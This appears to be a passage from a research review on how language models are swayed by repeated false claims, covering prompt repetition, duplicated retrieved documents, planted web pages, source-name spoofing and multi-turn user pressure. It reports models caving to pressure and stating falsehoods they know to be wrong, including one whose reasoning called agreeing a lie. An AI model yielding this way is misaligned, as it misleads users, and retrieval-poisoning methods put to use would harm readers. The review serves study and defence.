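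These figures measure accuracy, so a drop can include wrong answers other than the false one in the prompt. Adding one unrelated sentence lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy to 86.6 percent and GPT-4o's to 95.8 percent, which suggests that some of the drop after one copy of the false statement was not caused by the false claim. Fastowski and Kasneci did not test ten copies of the unrelated sentence, so there is no matching control for the drops after repeated copies of the false statement.

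GPT-4o gave the right answer 92.1 percent of the time after one false sentence in Fastowski and Kasneci's test, but GPT-5.5 gave the false answer on 98.2 percent of the facts it knew in Jeripity Venkata's. This is surprising because GPT-5.5 is much newer and was also reminded of its earlier answer, which should have helped. The two tests used different questions, prompts and scoring. Fastowski and Kasneci counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer, while Jeripity Venkata searched replies for the competing names. A reply such as "Gus Trikonis, not David Nutter" contains both names, and the published scoring rules do not cover this case. The rate for GPT-5.5 may therefore include some replies that corrected the falsehood.

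### Why confidence is a poor warning sign

A developer might hope to detect such manipulation by checking how certain the model is. Fastowski and Kasneci measured uncertainty mainly by entropy, which is how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when the tokens share it equally. They calculated it from the ten most probable tokens at each position in the answer, then averaged it across positions.

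Uncertainty rose by up to 56.6 percent when a falsehood led to a wrong answer. After repetition, it fell as much as 52.8 percent below its level on the unaltered prompts. A simplified case with only two possible answers shows why it would rise and then fall:

| Probability of "Hitchcock" | Probability of "Kubrick" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.10 |

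Without the false sentence, nearly all the probability is on Kubrick. The first copy brings the probabilities of the two names closer together, and entropy rises. More copies shift the probability to Hitchcock, and entropy falls again. Entropy reflects how concentrated the probability is, not whether the most probable answer is true. An alarm triggered by high entropy would therefore go off after a single copy that left the probability split between the two names, but not after ten copies that had moved most of it to Hitchcock.

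The real averages are harder to interpret than this example. Average uncertainty fell for wrong answers but levelled off for right ones. The model also answered more questions wrong as the number of copies grew, so each group's averages at one copy and at ten cover different questions. Even so, low uncertainty on wrong answers makes uncertainty an unreliable warning of errors.

Asking the model for its confidence works no better. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that handle images and text on spatial and physical questions. Three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer, yet average stated confidence never changed by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average went from 0.982 to 0.978.

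Different measures of confidence can also move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its answers were becoming more accurate. The probability the model assigned to its answer often rose in the same turns. Scores from a classifier that read the model's internal states also rose, whether the answers stayed wrong or became right.

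### Repetition and ratings of truth

Repetition also influences people. In a 1977 experiment, students rated statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them in earlier sessions. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested for the effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Participants first rated some statements for a quality such as interest, and later rated those statements and others for truth. The statements included "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "Mark Chapman assassinated JFK". Earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth ratings among both the people and the GPT-3 participants, but did not raise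 ratings of interest, importance or sentiment (how cheerful a statement is).

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the 100 statements with four newer models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, among 15 others that appeared once. The model could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. In the same context, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. They collected 336,000 ratings by varying the statements, feeds, models and qualities rated. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

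| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see a different pattern in each of four models. They attribute an illusory truth effect to Gemma because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose most, which they attribute to mere exposure, a general preference for the familiar. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth or importance, but it lowered the model's ratings of how interesting the statements were.

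Gemma and Qwen differ less clearly than these labels suggest. Repetition raised both models' truth ratings by about one point, and it also raised their ratings for the other qualities. The rise in truth ratings matters to someone worried about misinformation, whether or not importance ratings rise too.

The size of the effect also depended on how believable a statement was to begin with. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted the formula

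r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

where r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average when repeated. For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher of two randomness settings, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. A statement rated 2 when new would therefore rise to about 3.6, while one rated 6 would rise only to about 6.1. Gemma's ratings rose most for the statements it had found least believable. The top of the scale leaves little room for high ratings to rise, but leaving out statements rated above 6 hardly changed the estimates.

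The experiment compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether one exposure would have had the same effect. The models could also comment on the repeated post, and their own comments may have influenced the ratings. Random differences between feeds accounted for 25.3 percent of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between statements (24.3 percent). Together, the model, repetition and the quality being rated explained only 6.4 percent.

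Bouleimen and colleagues also did not check whether the models knew which statements were false, so they measured a shift in judgement about assorted trivia, while Fastowski and Kasneci measured the loss of answers that models had given correctly. Bouleimen and colleagues compare GPT-5-nano's null result with GPT-4o's resilience in that earlier study, but GPT-4o lost 30 points after ten copies. A model could plausibly give the same truth rating after five feeds and still repeat a falsehood placed directly before a question.

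### False premises in routine tasks

A model can also repeat a false statement that it would correct if asked directly. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", and it replied that the car had reached customers in 2012. When they put the same request inside a writing task, a literature review with a required format and a length limit, DeepSeek wrote the text without correcting the date.

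They tested eight models on 300 false premises of this kind. When the premises were presented alone, the models corrected them between 80 and 99 percent of the time. When the premises were part of a task, each model accepted some of those it had corrected, from 19.3 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6 percent for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 31.0 percent.

Those rates overstate what a user would see in a single request. The researchers tried up to ten task wordings per premise and counted the premise if any wording suppressed the correction. In a separate test with one combined set of task instructions, GPT-5.1 stated the falsehood without hedging on 30.0 percent of the premises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 60.0 percent.

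When instructions were added one at a time, background about the user, such as "I'm a grad student", raised the rate of stating the falsehood by an average of 0.4 points. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and a request for no extra explanation raised it by 10.1. Lack of space doesn't explain the effect of the limit, because Gemini 3 Flash stated more of the falsehoods when allowed 3,000 words (39.5 percent) than when allowed 50 (29.3 percent). When the user told Gemini 3 Flash to state the premise as fact without caveats, its rate reached 97.3 percent. Whether a model should follow that instruction is a question about obedience more than knowledge.

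Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error while doing the task. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal states at the words of the false premise were almost identical with and without the task, and so was the pattern of probabilities the model assigned to those words. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a token can draw only on text before it. In the printed examples, the length limit and the request for no explanation come after the premise, so they could not have changed the states there. Steering provides better evidence. Adding a vector that represents correction made the model correct the premise in 58.2 percent of the cases where the task had suppressed correction, so the information needed was often still available.

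### A changed answer and a changed belief

Fastowski and Kasneci call the effect of their repeated sentences "knowledge drift", meaning a change in a model's internal knowledge and beliefs. They also acknowledge that prompting does not change that internal knowledge, but the model might still treat the falsehood as true while the sentence is in its context.

Peng and colleagues also asked models whether the same passages were misinformation. GPT-4o recognised 91.4 percent of the false passages about single facts it knew. Many models in the study based answers on false passages, yet could identify them as false when asked. However, the test used only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100 percent. This may be why Qwen2.5-3B scored 73.5 percent and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 14.2 percent.

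Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked questions that depended on them. The model often went along with a false fact but almost always named the prompt as its source. It used the fact as its own knowledge in only 9 percent of its replies to simple questions. They also translated the model's intermediate states into the words those states most favoured. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often than when the system prompt was empty. For this measurement, the model read answers written by another version of the model, but the results were similar when it read only the prompt.

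That other version was trained further on documents about thousands of false facts, each accompanied by a prompt containing the fact. When its instructions contained a new false fact, it used the fact without naming the source in 86 percent of replies, and the words for falsity largely disappeared. The difference suggests that a model's ordinary response to a false prompt is closer to playing along than to belief. But the training changed the weights, and the comparison covers mainly one small model.

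*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports contrary evidence from truth probes, which are classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones based on a network's internal states. After a prompt asserted a false claim, the probes scored the claim as more like a known truth than a known falsehood, and they classified the original fact as false.

These results conflict less if the probes measure something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. After a prompt says that Hitchcock directed the film, a sentence repeating the claim is both coherent and likely, so a probe could label it true even if the network still encodes that it is false.

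The right answer can also be read from a network's internal states when the network doesn't give it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the small open model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, with five wordings of each falsehood. On 25 prompts, the researchers found the right answer in the internal states although the model didn't state it. That count was stable as long as the cutoff included at least the five highest-ranked words, but it collapsed when the right answer had to rank first. The right answer was usually one candidate among several rather than a settled belief that the model was hiding.

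Removing a repeated false claim from the context can stop most of the false answers it caused. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), some agents on a shared message board kept falsely claiming that a colleague was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which other agents had accepted this and asked the question again. With the whole conversation present, 58 percent of the answers were false. After the researchers removed the repeated claims, 2 percent were false, and the share of right answers rose from 18 to 80 percent. The agents had learned about the colleague's plans only from the conversation, so the experiment did not test a fact known from training.

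## Repeated claims across retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, the search system may supply several documents that make the same claim. Suppose a search returns five pages about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two independent pages name Kubrick as the director and three name Hitchcock, but those three are reprints of one article. A careful reader would count two sources for Kubrick and one for Hitchcock, while a model that counted each document separately would answer Hitchcock.

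Reprints are common in English-language news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for near-copies of 200,000 English news articles at other outlets and found them for 18.9 percent of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and missed many copies. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 123 were real copies, nearly all of them news-agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

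### What another report is worth

When both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, a report that is right 65 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of being right about it. If three such reports agree and are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 86 percent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 65 percent.

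Many real reports fall somewhere between these cases. Two journalists at the same press conference will share some errors and make others separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and have a correlation of ρ. Together, k such reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

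independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Exact copies have ρ = 1 and are worth one report however many there are.

### Siding with the majority

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, the study of complete false passages mentioned earlier, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tested larger sets of passages. They first recorded each model's answer to a question without any supporting text, then supplied some passages that supported this remembered answer and others that supported a different answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the remembered one, excluding replies of "uncertain".

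| Passages supporting the remembered answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Both models generally gave the answer supported by the larger group of passages. Stored knowledge also affected their answers, since GPT-4 kept its remembered answer half the time when two of three passages contradicted it. This did not always help, because only about half of GPT-4's remembered answers were correct.

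Following the majority is sensible if the passages are independent. These passages were different texts, so the experiment can't show whether a model would give the same weight to three copies of one text.

### Many wordings of one document

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared different documents with rewordings of a single one. The test used GroupQA, which has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?", and 15,058 web documents. Each question has about nine documents, split almost equally between the two answers. The models saw only the text, not the website's name or the date. Four models agreed with the majority of the documents 68 to 73 percent of the time when they read all the documents on a question.

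For 200 of the questions, Naphade then gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. Distinct documents flipped 63 to 68 percent of the answers, depending on the model, while paraphrases of one opposing document flipped 70 to 77 percent. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents flipped more answers when there were one or two, and paraphrases flipped more when there were three or more.

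Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. The paraphrases' advantage was only 6 to 12 percentage points on 200 questions, though it appeared in all four models. Document quality could also have contributed to this advantage. An automatic rating classed three quarters of the collection as weak evidence, and one printed excerpt labelled as a "no" document is just a bibliography entry. A set of distinct documents may include several like this, which would dilute the better ones, whereas paraphrases of a relevant document all stay on the subject.

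The advantage of paraphrases over distinct documents also depended on what else was in the context. When the models started with one document on each side, they changed their answers less often. Distinct documents then became more persuasive than paraphrases in Llama-3.1-70B, but paraphrases remained more persuasive in some of the smaller models.

Asking a model which document most influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26 percent of 200 questions, compared with about 11 percent for a random guess among the nine documents. The task is hard because several documents may make the same point, so removing any one of them may change very little.

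The study also reports that larger models' answers change less when documents are added, but the figures for this are inconsistent. It defines "plasticity" as the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" once the model has the documents, and gives 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B. A formula fitted to ten models, 0.180 × (billions of weights)^−0.097, gives about 0.12 for a model of that size, sixteen times as much. The 0.0074 figure is probably not an average absolute change, because it nearly equals the difference between the model's average probability of "yes" before the documents (0.681) and after (0.688), in which increases and decreases cancel out. Neither number is a good basis for comparing models.

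### Repetition against credibility

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models trust one government register over two anonymous accounts, as a reader reasonably might. It used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The facts concerned invented people, buildings and products, so the models had no stored answer. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose one value. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much these attributions shifted the probabilities the model gave the two values.

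With one table on each side, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media in three ways:

| What supported the social media claim | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 |
| One table that named both accounts | 6.2 |
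| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 |

Adding a second account without a second table had little effect, and the models still preferred the government source. Showing the same account's table twice shifted their preferences almost as much as showing two tables from two accounts, and all 13 models then favoured the social media claim. This is the clearest evidence that repeated text has an effect of its own, because the number of sources and the number of copies varied separately.

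Telling the models to assess credibility, and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice", weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original would have answered without the repeated table. The training minimised

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

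where D is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent when the choice was between a government source and no named source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. It had trained only on newspapers and private individuals, so what it learned carried over to other kinds of source.

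The remedy has so far worked on one small model that chose between two tables without writing out any reasoning. Simply deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in this test, as Schuster and colleagues point out, but real documents are harder to deduplicate.

### Copies, outlets and wording

Metales and colleagues tested the same question with short news reports. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed the reports to invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the percentage they accepted when given reports.

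| | Llama-3.2-3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |

Because the people in the reports were invented, a model could judge a claim only from the reports themselves, and models accepted true and false claims at about the same rate. Accepting a claim was therefore sometimes reasonable. The more meaningful result is that the two smaller models accepted claims much more often when copies of a report were added, even though the copies added no evidence. The increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to rule out chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro did accept every claim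 that came in three differently worded versions. Different wording suggests that reports are independent, although someone could have reworded a single article.

The smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, although some of phi4's decline came from answers it did not finish. Attributing identical text to rival news outlets also seemed to lower acceptance. When the three copies carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance rate fell from 90 to 55 percent.

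Llama-3.2-3B rejected every claim when all three copies came from one outlet, but it was also one of the 13 models swayed by a repeated table from one account. The model had to judge a single claim in one test and choose between two in the other, which may explain the difference. Either way, it does not seem to apply a single rule for counting sources.

Stored knowledge reduced the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it. For false claims about well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate from 7 to 24 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6 to 16 percent. Three differently worded reports raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to 31 percent. Acceptance was similarly limited for true reports that a known fact had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11 percent of these after three copies and 41 percent after three differently worded reports.

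### When copies add little

In some tests, repetition made almost no difference. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1 to 12 billion weights on 1,900 questions about fictional events. Every document in the context supported the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | One document | Five copies of it | Five paraphrases of it | Five documents of different kinds |
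|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

This result is consistent with the other experiments. Here the documents supported only one answer and the models had no stored answer, so there was no competing answer for the copies to override. A model that failed to find the answer in one copy of a document usually failed to find it in the second too. In the previous experiments, the model had already understood the claim, and repetition could determine whether the model accepted it.

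Ross and colleagues attribute the gain in the last column to diversity. They repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on 252 questions whose documents never contained the answer's exact wording, and diverse documents still helped. But the kind of document also mattered. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single encyclopedia-style document gave 84.6 percent correct answers, compared with 61.9 percent for a social media post. Every set of five included an encyclopedia-style document. For Gemma-3-12B, one such document scored 82.4 percent, higher than all five kinds together. These figures come from a somewhat larger set of questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, much of the apparent benefit of diversity could come from including one document that is easy to use. Other studies disagree about whether more varied search results improve answers at all, according to *Finding the Right Balance* (2026).

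There is also some evidence that models discount copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact repetitions moved most models much less than the effect of a single message would predict. A discount can still be too small, since a copy should have no effect.

### Telling the model which reports are related

Metales and colleagues tested a simple remedy, adding a note that the three copies were reprints of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to Llama-3.2-3B or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the false claims fell from 76 percent to zero, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It had accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report with no note, so it was treating the note as a warning about the story rather than as a reason to count the three copies as one.

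Medical evidence poses a similar problem, because one clinical trial often leads to several publications. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave these publications too much weight as evidence for a claim. Models that recognised in a separate task that the publications came from the same trial did not always discount them.

The opposite error is to discount related reports too much. Shao and colleagues tested this with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each prompt listed six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. It also stated that each report was 65 percent reliable and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The researchers used this information to calculate the exact probability and compared it with the model's estimate. They then told the models to count only the earliest report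 from each source.

That rule is correct when the later reports are copies. When reports from the same source erred independently, following it meant discarding four useful reports out of six. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 such cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from the rule itself, so both models' estimates had been almost exactly right without it. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 cases, and its estimates improved slightly. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error when the reports were independent and reduced it by about the same amount when they were copies.

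The best recent models can therefore weigh independent reports correctly when the prompt states how the reports are related. Web pages seldom include that information, and the experiment did not require the models to infer it.

### Splitting and grouping records

A search system affects how much weight a source gets, even without any copying, when it decides where one record ends and the next begins. Many systems cut long pages into pieces and pass each piece to the model as a separate record. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) took four 40-word excerpts from one document and presented them as either one record or four, keeping the words and their order the same. They measured the probability of an answer that agreed with the excerpts relative to its opposite, in four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

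Splitting the document into four records raised that probability by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging excerpts from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The way a system divides text into records can therefore give one source too much weight or several sources too little, even if their wording is unchanged.

Four records have more headings and identifiers than one, and these extra 43 to 63 tokens caused part of the change. Liu and colleagues ran a stricter version in which every prompt had six slots and the same length, and only the placement of the words varied. All 16 effects were still positive, but they ranged from 0.6 to 13.3 points, and four were small enough to be due to chance. The earlier, larger figures describe what an ordinary search system might produce, but the stricter version gives a better estimate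 of the effect of the boundaries between records.

The effect was less consistent with invented product recommendations. Splitting four pieces written from the same publicity brief increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. The order of the records could matter more than their grouping. In Qwen3-8B, merging four independent sources reduced their influence by 41 points in one order and increased it by 50 in the reverse order.

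To fix this, they group the records before the model reads them. A separate program first decides which records take their evidence for a claim from the same source. It then removes exact copies within each group and combines the remaining passages into one record, so that each group counts only once. In the example about *2001*, the three reprints would become one record, which would keep any detail that appeared in only one of them. Reviewers of medical research do something similar. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for them, asks them to link reports of the same study and keep the useful information from each.

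Documents have to be grouped separately for each claim. Two articles may quote the same laboratory measurement but contain separate interviews, so they count as one source for the measurement and two for what the interviews support. Grouping also controls only what goes into the context, and the model may still give one record more weight because of its position. The experiments measured influence and did not test whether grouping made answers more accurate.

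### Finding the true sources

The remedy depends on knowing which records come from the same source. Liu and colleagues supplied that information in their experiments, and they prove that a program can't always recover it from the text. If the same two pages could have come from one source or from two, no rule based only on the pages can be right in both cases. The results for splitting and merging show that both kinds of mistake are harmful.

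Metales and colleagues tested two automatic methods for linking articles that share a source. The first, which compares sequences of five words, linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. The second measures what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article are missing from the earlier one. A low share suggests a rewrite, because independent reporters usually add some of these details. This method caught 91 percent of rewrites by the language model phi4, or 74 percent when phi4 also had to invent extra details, and wrongly linked 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. However, it recognised 17 percent of real articles that shared a source, because journalists who rework a press release usually add their own material.

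The researchers then inserted invented claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models one report from each group that the two methods had found. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67 percent to 9 percent for copies, 14 percent for rewrites and 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. Unlike the experiments on record boundaries, this test shows directly that grouping can prevent false answers.

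### Planted documents

Someone who wants a model to give a false answer can publish pages for its search system to find. The pages only have to rank well and agree with one another. Since the search system passes on a limited number of documents, each planted page it includes may also push out one that contradicts it. In the 2023 results, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 86 percent of the time when two of the three passages supported it, but 30 percent when only one did, so replacing a single passage could reverse the usual outcome.

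Simple counting rules offer little protection. Suppose a system accepts a claim only if it appears in two groups of unrelated documents, and its detector recognises each copy with probability 0.92. The chance that at least one of ten copies passes for a new source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

With twenty copies it would be 0.81. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, 57 percent of the copied false claims got past such a rule. The rule also blocked half of the true claims because they had only one source.

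*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing in the text authenticates it. If models prefer government agencies, an attacker can exploit this by putting an agency's name on a page. A system that uses source names to group or rank documents therefore has to verify those names outside the text.

Naphade suggests deliberately retrieving documents that disagree, since models were harder to sway when they had seen both sides. But a model may well answer incorrectly even when the documents include the correct information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models sets of documents that included plausible misinformation. GPT-5 reached the right answer in 61.5 percent of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6 percent and Gemini 2.5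 Pro in 38.6 percent. Newer models may do better, but these were among the leading systems of 2025.

Grouping by source does not help when separate sources each write their own account of the same falsehood, because there are no copies to remove. When two such sources backed each false claim in the simulation, Llama-3.2-3B accepted 28 percent of the claims, phi4 60 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69 percent, with or without grouping.

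## Pressure over a conversation and recovery afterwards

A user can keep arguing for a false claim after the model answers, which a document can't do. For example, a user who believes that Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* can reject the answer "Kubrick", repeat the claim more firmly and then cite an expert. Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training based on human ratings, since people often prefer answers that match their own views. Once the model agrees with the false claim, its own wrong answer also stays in the context.

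### When pressure outweighs a known fact

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, treat giving in as the crossing of a threshold. They offer a model two possible answers and measure its preference for the truth as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

They calculate S once with a neutral prompt and once after someone has endorsed the false answer. The model's choice flips if the endorsement lowers S by more than its neutral value. Suppose a model finds Kubrick, the correct answer, 20 times as probable as Hitchcock, so that S, the natural log of that ratio, is about 3. An endorsement that lowers S by 2 leaves Kubrick ahead by 2.7 to 1, and one that lowers it by 4 puts Hitchcock ahead by the same odds. A model may flip because it barely knew the fact or because it is easily swayed, and the flip rate alone doesn't show which.

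One study tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights, using facts that each model knew and a single message of pressure. The models switched from the correct answer 17 percent of the time when the user believed a false answer but was very unsure, and 47 percent when the user was very sure. They switched 46 percent of the time when a random person vouched for the false answer and 55 percent when an expert did. Telling the models that the user was a professor, without naming an answer, changed less than 1 percent of their answers.

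Larger models generally resisted better. Assistant training usually made large models more resistant still, but it could make small ones easier to sway. This may partly explain why the earlier experiments on false sentences found that such training could have either effect.

### From one challenge to twenty-five

Tests of this kind have grown longer. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues introduced FlipFlop, which challenged a model's answer once, with a prompt such as "Are you sure?", and recorded whether the answer changed. In FARM, published in 2024, Rongwu Xu and colleagues took factual questions that the model had answered correctly, tried to persuade it of a false answer over a conversation, and then checked whether it still gave the correct one.

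Several tests from 2025 followed a model through repeated challenges. SYCON Bench, for example, used five-turn conversations and measured how soon and how often a model changed its position. A model that answers Kubrick, Hitchcock, Kubrick, Hitchcock, Hitchcock first changes at the second answer and changes three times. Neither measure shows whether a change was justified. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) criticises SYCON Bench and another 2025 test, SycEval, for failing to separate giving in to pressure from accepting a good reason.

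Five turns are also too few. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversation to 25 turns and used a second language model to play the user. This simulated user never gave up its false belief and had to find a new argument each time, using one of 24 tactics. A judge model recorded a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions on which each model had collapsed. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 questions based on stereotypes.

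| | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 62 |

Most collapses over false facts came within ten turns, though GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on another 20 questions after that. The figures include two to eight questions per model on which even the first reply did not state the correct position. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches them to hold on to a correct fact. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

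In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights use sensors that weigh cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly said that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning just before that reply, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. Among the examined cases where a model gave in to a false claim, the correct fact was still in the written reasoning in 83 percent of those for DeepSeek and Gemini, and in 50 percent of those for Claude Sonnet 5. Forgetting therefore can't explain most of these failures, although written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

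DeepSeek collapsed on 50 percent of the false facts within five turns when the simulated user adapted its arguments to the model's replies, compared with 20 percent when the user followed SYCON Bench's fixed scripts. The model's position weakened after 44.3 percent of emotional appeals, about twice the rate for appeals to logic. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering. Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the tested models, which could have affected its own score. A human checker agreed with 88 of 100 of its verdicts.

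Few people would contradict an assistant 25 times in a row. Pulipaka and colleagues tested shorter conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages about everyday matters such as a complaint against a colleague. They also used newer models. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4 percent of 390 scenarios, Grok 4.6 in 26.2 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4 percent. These failures include undeserved praise and one-sided advice as well as false facts. The most common failure was abandoning a supported position without new evidence, which happened in 33 percent of scenarios on average. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply. The rates probably overstate how often ordinary users see these failures, because the researchers favored scenarios that another model had already failed.

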